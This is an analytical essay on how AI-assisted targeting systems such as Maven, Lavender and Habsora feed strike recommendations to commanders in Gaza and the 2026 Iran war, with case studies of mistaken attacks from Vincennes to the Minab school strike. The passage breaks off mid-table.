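The disagreement is partly about words, because "selecting" a target can mean picking a truck from a convoy or keeping a lock on one that a pilot has already marked. A video of the strike would look the same in either case, so an investigator would need the drone's log or a reliable account from its crew to establish whether the drone or the pilot chose the truck.

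## How AI-recommended targets reach the commander who approves them

A commander can use an ordinary aircraft and bomb to strike a target that software found. Directive 3000.09 does not cover that software. Yet the software reduces thousands of vehicles, buildings or people to a short list before anyone asks the commander to approve a strike, and the commander considers only the targets on that list.

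Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from military officials, companies that sell the software, and insiders who speak to journalists anonymously. Officials and companies have reasons to emphasise speed and success, while soldiers who talk to reporters are probably more likely than their colleagues to have misgivings. Armed forces have published almost no logs or test results that could settle the disagreements between these accounts.

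### From sensor data to an approval request

The best-documented of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses public demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book on the project and unpublished company documents to reconstruct how the system works.

The software first combines data from sources that can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. One map is much quicker to read than printouts from several terminals, but a symbol on it can hide differences between its sources. For example,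 a launcher symbol might combine a drone image from ten minutes ago with a two-year-old database entry on the building next door. Unless the display shows both dates, an officer may assume both are current.

Computer-vision models label possible targets in video or satellite imagery, and each label appears on the screen with a yellow box. The models also assign confidence scores, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. Objects that score too low presumably get no box, so nobody reviews them unless an analyst is watching the same footage. The screen may also show only the highest-scoring label. If a model scores a vehicle 60% launcher and 35% crane truck, the analyst may see only "launcher". Large language models can then search thousands of these detections for patterns and describe them in prose, but the description may not show which detections it is based on.

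Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels, and CSIS says the software makes this quick and straightforward. This check may be the last time anyone compares a label with its image.

The software can then propose and rank ways to attack. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The interface also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Any option that is not in the ranking drops out at this stage. Waiting until evening, when a street has emptied, might be the best choice, but it will not come first in a ranking by time to strike. An article in War on the Rocks, a site for defence commentary, uses the term "triage trap" for software that determines which options a commander ever sees.

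Finally, staff assemble the package, in steps that Defense One (2026) lists for CENTCOM. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list. A weaponeer matches munitions to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for units. Maven can shorten at least some of these steps.

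How much evidence an approver sees depends on their place in the chain of command. An officer at a Maven terminal can look at the imagery and order the strike from the same screen. CSIS does not describe what a general receives when approving a list of 200 targets. There is better evidence for Israel, because The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with its military's systems. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. Reports to senior commanders, however, did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former senior official doubted that the reports' writers always knew.

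A commander who does not know where two findings came from cannot judge whether they confirm each other. Suppose one program identifies a man by his phone number and another places him at home by the phone's location. If he has given the phone to his brother, who lives in the same house, the two findings will match but both will be wrong. A commander who knew that both relied on the phone could ask for a photograph or a recording of the man's voice.

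### Lavender and Habsora in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of how AI-recommended targets reach commanders concern the Israeli military in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. An AI system called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other physical objects to analysts as targets, and another, Lavender, suggests people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

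They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for them in everyone else. People familiar with the system told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones and addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. Officers set a threshold above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person entered the family home.

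About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The 90% is the share of flags that were right, so about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. If the sample held 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly lie between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 names. That range applies only to the threshold at which staff drew the sample. The same officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers under broader definitions. The share of wrong names would then rise,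 and nobody has reported a second sample. The staff had also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than membership of its military wing.

Checking the target's sex could catch only some of these errors. It would show when a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not when he had given it to his son or brother, which the officer described as the most common mistake.

The Washington Post reported a wider range of review times, from three minutes to five hours for a recommendation from either system. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. At the start of the war, the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction fell from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

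### Who could approve a strike in Gaza

While software lengthened the list of targets, the Israeli military moved approval down the chain of command. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and sites that had never been priorities, and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each attack. In earlier wars, officers had often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely been ten or more. Kingsley and his colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and verified the orders with officers familiar with them.

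Under a casualty threshold, the more dangerous strikes normally go to a more senior person for approval. Raising the threshold to 20 left most of those decisions with the officers who were also under pressure to find targets. These officers needed senior approval mainly for strikes near sensitive sites such as schools, and for the few that endangered more than 100 people. One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

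The estimate of civilian harm also came partly from software. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents had left. Officers then usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. For example, if a building had 40 residents before the war and phone use in its sector had fallen by three-quarters, the estimate would be ten. If three displaced families of seven had moved in, the true number would be 31, but the approving officer would still see ten, well below the limit of 20. Three officers told the Times that the model ignored how people cluster together in wartime. Hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. The military rarely counted the dead afterwards, so officers could not learn how inaccurate the model was.

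Starting in November 2023, the military tightened some rules and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the claim that software chose targets. In an account first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Habsora as a tool that suggests where analysts should look, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. They say that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. A human analyst must identify each target after an independent examination, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also say that commanders must weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike. This contradicts the claim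 by Abraham's sources that a fixed number of permitted civilian deaths applied to all junior militants. The IDF told The Washington Post that their tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

Much of this could be true even if the insiders' accounts are accurate, because it describes what the procedures required. At least eight officers told The New York Times that verification varied between units. Some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The written rules probably required more verification than some units carried out in the first months of the war. How many units fell short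 is unknown, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

One denial is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In April 2024 the military said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", in a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). Yet a year earlier the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had given a lecture at Tel Aviv University about software that predicted which people were dangerous from their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people of "flesh and blood" made the decisions. Abraham, who obtained footage of the lecture, does not quote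 him naming Lavender, and the officer's example came from 2021.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, and a missile hit a school in Minab. The number of targets struck had passed 5,500 by 11 March. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

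Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. In sworn court testimony on 15 June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven, running xAI's Grok model, had helped forces direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, according to Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*. Stanley's office runs Maven, so he was vouching for his own programme, but a sworn figure carries more weight than one given in a press briefing.

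Other reports name a different model. Sources told the Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, that Maven with Anthropic's Claude had "suggested hundreds of targets", given their coordinates and ranked them. Maven may have run both models. If the sources were right about "hundreds", staff may have identified a good part of the first day's targets through ordinary work before the war.

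The main public evidence on the human role is a video by Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He said humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, and that AI tools, which he did not name, had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. If the command followed this rule, a person approved each decision to fire, but his statement does not show what that person looked at or for how long.

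Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a Council on Foreign Relations event that American forces had conducted over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance". That phrase could cover both a launcher that software found in a satellite image and a bunker known for twenty years, for which software only assigned the aircraft. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, or how many of its proposals staff rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

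An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS cites this as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. The comparison covers output and doesn't include an error rate. Many of the 2,000 were probably moving data between machines, which software does better. But a cell with a hundredth of the staff has far fewer people who might remember, for example, that a building had become a clinic.

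### How strong the evidence from Ukraine is

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified to the US Congress in September 2026 that AI has shortened Ukrainian decisions from hours to minutes. Military Times, which reported her remark, named no unit or system and gave no measurement. The claim is plausible, because software can compare drone video and radio intercepts much faster than people who pass messages between offices. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site, Project Maven was being used in support of Ukraine by 2022. NDTV, citing a 2024 New York Times report, says Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue called the war the project's "laboratory", although the United States withheld some functions there, including precise targeting data.

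None of this shows how the saved time had been used. If a drone crew used to spend two hours just waiting for coordinates and now gets them in five minutes, its commander may have as long as before to consider the strike, with more recent information. But if those two hours included a second look at the target, the commander has lost a safeguard. A researcher would need time-stamped records from before and after a unit adopted the software to tell which happened.

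### The arithmetic of approval time

A day has 1,440 minutes, so the average time available for each target is

minutes per target = 1,440 × number of approvers ÷ targets per day

If 1,000 targets arrive in 24 hours, a single approver has 1.4 minutes for each target, and ten approvers dividing the work have 14 minutes for each. The table applies the same formula to the published totals. The Israeli figure comes from an announcement on 2 November 2023, about 26 days into the war, that Habsora had helped the military bomb 12,000 targets.

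| Campaign and period | Targets struck | Average per day | One approver | Ten approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Iran, 96 hours in Stanley's testimony | 2,000 | 500 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Iran, first 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Gaza, first 26 days | 12,000 | about 460 | 3.1 minutes | 31 minutes |

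The commander in the earlier example of a house under attack had ten minutes of drone video to watch, which would fit into 14 minutes but not 1.4 minutes.

These averages assume that people approve targets around the clock, one at a time, on the day of the strike. Assuming round-the-clock work overstates the time available for each target. If ten approvers work twelve-hour shifts, only five are on duty at once, and the average falls from 14 minutes per target to seven. But approvers probably have more time than the averages suggest if some of the work is done before the day of the strike. Hvylya reports that CENTCOM keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and that its tasking orders typically look two days ahead, so staff could have reviewed many of the first day's targets over weeks or months. Suppose they had reviewed 900 of the 1,000 before the war. One approver would then have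 14 minutes for each of the 100 new ones. But the earlier reviews would be out of date, and even a one-minute check of each for changes would take that approver 15 hours.

The War on the Rocks article gives the same figure of about 86 seconds per decision and argues that existing reviews were not designed for that pace. This is a fair warning about workload, but it does not show that any American officer spent 86 seconds on a target, because the number of approvers and the share of targets approved in advance are not public. The 20 seconds reported from Gaza, by contrast, comes from an officer describing his own work.

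Staffing figures suggest that the shortest checks were partly a choice about how much time to spend on junior militants. If the 300 soldiers in the Israeli target centre worked twelve-hour shifts, they had 3,600 working hours a day. At 20 seconds per name, they could have checked all 37,000 names in under an hour and a half. At five hours per name, the upper end of the reported range, the list would have taken them 51 days, but strikes could begin before they finished it. Even at that pace they could have vetted about 720 targets a day, more than the 460 or so bombed daily with Habsora's help. This is a rough bound, because not all 300 were vetting and other units also proposed targets. One of Abraham's sources openly defended the short checks, saying it was not worth investing manpower and time in junior militants.

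### Better information or a faster signature

Supporters of these systems argue that they give commanders more relevant information sooner. A five-minute-old picture is safer for everyone near the target than a two-hour-old one. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that finding an enemy's capabilities faster would shorten a war and reduce casualties. Software can also help staff find reasons not to strike. Feldstein told Congress that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. For example, it could flag a new playground beside a building that the database still lists as a barracks. The War on the Rocks article proposes having a second AI system challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while staff prepare it.

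That proposal takes into account that a lawful strike may still be a bad idea. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A commander might hold fire because the target is negotiating a ceasefire through a back channel, which no sensor would detect. However, a second system trained on similar data may miss the same things as the first, and its objections take time to read. The proposal would help most if staff had to answer each objection before the request could go forward.

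Witnesses at the September hearing doubted that the person who approves a target could use the information. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said. In her view, the approver often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that compressing the process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised meaningful discernment before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that statistical systems can produce very different outputs from slightly different inputs, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how the more complex ones arrived at a recommendation.

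The commission opened the hearing with a case from 2004. During a patrol in Kirkuk, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A drone video would have shown two men with a machine gun, and most recognition software would have correctly labelled them as armed. The example is a little unfair, because few commanders who approve air strikes have ever seen their targets' faces. But it shows how a correct label can lead to a wrong decision, an error that better classification would not prevent.

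The effect of targeting software may depend on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. An analyst who no longer spends most of the day collecting data can examine ten targets more thoroughly or pass on a hundred. In both the recent Israeli and American campaigns, there appears to have been pressure to produce more targets. Israeli officers described superiors shouting for more. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who said the systems used in the American campaign had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, but the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. Feldstein told O'Connor that armed forces were using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

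There is little evidence yet on whether the software reduces civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it had. Civilian harm there rose after the software arrived. This does not show that the software caused the rise, since commanders may have loosened their rules or attacked more often at the same time. But the finding does count against assuming that better information alone leads to fewer deaths.

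The Pentagon could produce better evidence from its own records. At the hearing, Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and Klasing proposed that its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties disclose whether AI had contributed to an incident. The Pentagon may struggle to do either, because in May its inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, funding for the programme's data platform had ended and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

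Records of rejected recommendations would be especially informative. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, as in the Israeli sample, and the errors occur independently, the chance that 50 in a row contain no error is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An officer who approves all 50 has therefore almost certainly approved at least one wrong target. A log of approvals, refusals and the minutes spent on each would let a commander notice this within a day or two, without waiting for casualty reports.

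## What investigations of mistaken attacks found

Armed forces rarely publish the logs needed to work out how often commanders approve a wrong target. After a mistaken attack, however, investigators can sometimes compare what the commander believed with what the equipment recorded, and some of their findings become public.

### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The flight lasted seven minutes. Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

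Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. Its report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with a second-by-second recording of what the ship's Aegis system had detected. Rogers believed that an F-14 fighter had left the civilian route, was ignoring his warnings, and was descending towards his ship at increasing speed. The aircraft had not answered the warnings, but the recording showed it climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code.

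The F-14 label came from one stray signal. An operator had queried the aircraft with an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which sends a radio challenge and reads the code that comes back. He had set the device to the distance of the airport, and he had to change that setting by hand to follow the aircraft as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. The device made a single detection of a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a military aircraft still on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label in the system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the room questioned the label.

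The false report that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was losing altitude, although his screen would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that he had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers was watching the large displays, which could not show altitude in real time.

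Rogers showed some restraint. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and his air-warfare officer asked to do so, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft.

Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of CENTCOM, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe may be right that the false report did not cause the decision, but an accurate report that the aircraft was still climbing might have given Rogers a reason to wait.

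Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference. Without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the classification rule contributed more to the attack than the stray signal did. The inquiry lists eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the attack, and ten civilian flights scheduled for that Sunday alone. On an ordinary day, therefore, a departing aircraft was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. The gun battle in progress made an attack more likely than usual, but nobody on the ship seems to have started from the ordinary odds. The regional command had first sent its ships airline schedules only five days earlier. Even the schedules were weak evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, because Flight 655 left 27 minutes late.

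The equipment had not malfunctioned. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Its limits still mattered, because the crew had to compensate for a manual range setting and a display that did not show altitude while the ship was turning hard at 30 knots. Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, and the less experienced officer who took over that officer's position provided no effective second check on the reports.

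Crowe recommended formal steps for designating a target, a rule that a senior officer confirm any report that changes the assessment just before firing, and a study of whether the large display should show if an aircraft is climbing or descending. He judged that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he knew. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer for passing on unchecked information, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

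Without the recording, the public might still believe that the airliner was diving. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, published in the Los Angeles Times after Fogarty reported, described how Crowe had at first said that the plane was diving and outside its corridor. Three other crew members had supported the petty officer's account of a descent.

### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft in 2003

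The crew of the *Vincennes* misread a correct radar track, but in the first Patriot accident of the Iraq war, the software applied the wrong label.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Nearby, an American Patriot air-defence battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The crew queried the track for a friendly IFF (identification friend or foe) code and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

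The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The board found that the criteria in Patriot's computer had caused it to misclassify the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a Tornado coming down to land fitted them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A commander could therefore have been told truthfully that the system recognised anti-radiation missiles without learning how many other things it would mistake for one.

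The battery's training made the error more dangerous. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not practised spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

Several other safeguards failed that night. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the Tornado. The board concluded that the aircraft's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The airmen did not know about the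 fault, so they could not follow the procedures for returning without a working IFF. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

Britain introduced an IFF check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and began modifying the Tornado so that every IFF failure would trigger a warning. The board could not order changes to Patriot. It asked that the US investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on the American response.

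Two more incidents followed. On 24 March an American F-16 pilot fired at and hit a radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his jet as a ballistic missile.

According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, Patriot units had tightened their procedures after the Tornado shootdown and were keeping launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer told a battery to bring its launchers to ready, apparently to keep open the option of firing. He did not order it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Because an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire in automatic mode, the new precaution depended on everyone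 remembering which mode the battery was in.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It credited the system with substantial success against ballistic missiles but found three faults. The IFF mode that was supposed to protect allied aircraft performed very poorly. The air-defence units in the region did not share a good enough picture of the sky. Patriot's operating methods were largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq faced a few missiles among a great many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

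The IFF finding is the most troubling for commanders because specialists already knew of the fault. The Defense Science Board noted that training exercises had exposed it many times, and said it was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Batteries still went to war with procedures that treated a missing IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

### A firefight in 2009 and the Kabul strike of 2021

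The two cases above involved complex machines, but in two attacks in Afghanistan people reached equally false conclusions by watching and listening for themselves, so automation alone does not explain these mistakes.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. They wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

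Ramos had three sources that agreed, which is more than many commanders get, but they may not have been independent. The gunners were probably looking in the same direction as the snipers, and if either team had heard about the intercepts, it was already expecting an enemy there. Ramos opposes handing lethal decisions to machines but accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wrote this personal account seventeen years later, and there is no published inquiry to check it against.

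The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 had an official review. Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

The commander of the strike cell wrongly concluded from several accurate observations that the car carried explosives for another attack on the airport. Intelligence reports had warned of a white Corolla, and crews had followed Ahmadi's for about eight hours. They had seen him visit places that analysts considered suspicious and load containers, which journalists later reported had held water. A colleague's computer bag looked like the one the airport bomber had carried.

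Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the strike to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief) and breakdowns in communication. He said there had been a real threat involving a white Corolla, but the crews had never detected the right car. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though visible to someone looking for it.

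The missile hit the car it was aimed at, and no public account attributes the choice of car to software. The crews had eight hours of video, compared with ten minutes in the earlier example of a platoon under fire. The longer observation mostly gave them more material to fit to their original suspicion, rather than protecting against error.

Said recommended better sharing of information between the strike cell and others, a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike, and procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as a "red team" whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. A red team would probably have helped more than another camera, because nobody involved had both the time and the standing to say that the man might be delivering water. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. Its first public statements had again been wrong. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint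 Chiefs, had called the strike "righteous" a few days after it.

### The Minab school strike of 2026

American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. No official inquiry report is public, so the evidence consists of physical traces, which outsiders can examine, and officials' statements to journalists.

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Satellite images taken after the attack showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Older images show that the school once stood inside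 a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times found that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, a commercial satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) quoted two officials in March as saying that a preliminary military investigation had concluded that the United States carried out the attack on the school. President Donald Trump had earlier blamed Iran without offering evidence. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* described a preliminary US assessment which found that American forces were "likely" responsible, had not intended to hit a school and might have relied on dated intelligence. Airwars (2026) notes that by June the US government had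 not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

The number of dead remains disputed. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview carried by WBOI, cites Drop Site News reporting that at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Airwars counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times gives at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, and The Intercept reported at least 175 in March. Later counts by journalists and monitors are lower than The Intercept's early figure, which often happens as investigators match names to bodies, but nobody has published a reconciliation of the counts.

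Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it. The main military intelligence database still classified the site as an IRGC facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes in 2019, but they logged them in a system that was not connected to that database. Whoever approved the strike would therefore have seen a military compound. Neither that person's identity nor the material they reviewed is public.

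According to a New York Times report in June, cited by NDTV, targeting staff had worked from seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear, but imagery from 2019 should have shown the wall and the football pitch. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or too coarse, or the officials looked at them without recognising a school. Staff needed new images if theirs were out of date, but new images might not have helped if the officials had failed to recognise a school.

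The officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle the target list. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing proposed targets and checking that each one suited the operation's aims. People familiar with the review said that before this attack, the Maven software reduced much of that work to minutes. No one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site beforehand.

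More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether staff had used Palantir's Maven software to identify the Minab school as a target, and no published finding answers the question. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

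Both accounts could be true. Staff may have treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the software had checked the target, when nobody had asked it to. A commander would have had trouble noticing this, because a target that has passed a check may look the same on the screen as one that nobody has checked. The old classification would have been dangerous even without AI, just as wrong target information was in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The software may have changed how much time staff spent on each entry, and with it the chance that somebody would look up the school, which had its own website.

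A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's findings are not binding. The White House dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies, which suggests that Minab was not the only faulty entry. The Pentagon has not confirmed any change to its own procedures.

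The inquiry's report does not appear to have become public by early December. An official told the Associated Press, in a July account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were telling staff in October that the report would not appear before the November elections.

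### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the failures by the three kinds of information a commander weighs. The entries for Minab come largely from anonymous officials, and those for 2009 from one officer's memory.

| Case | Tactical situation | Weapon and system performance | Procedures and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Captain believed an airliner was a descending F-14 | Radar data correct; IFF range set by hand; no live altitude on large displays | Nobody checked reports against the readout; a reshuffle weakened the second check |
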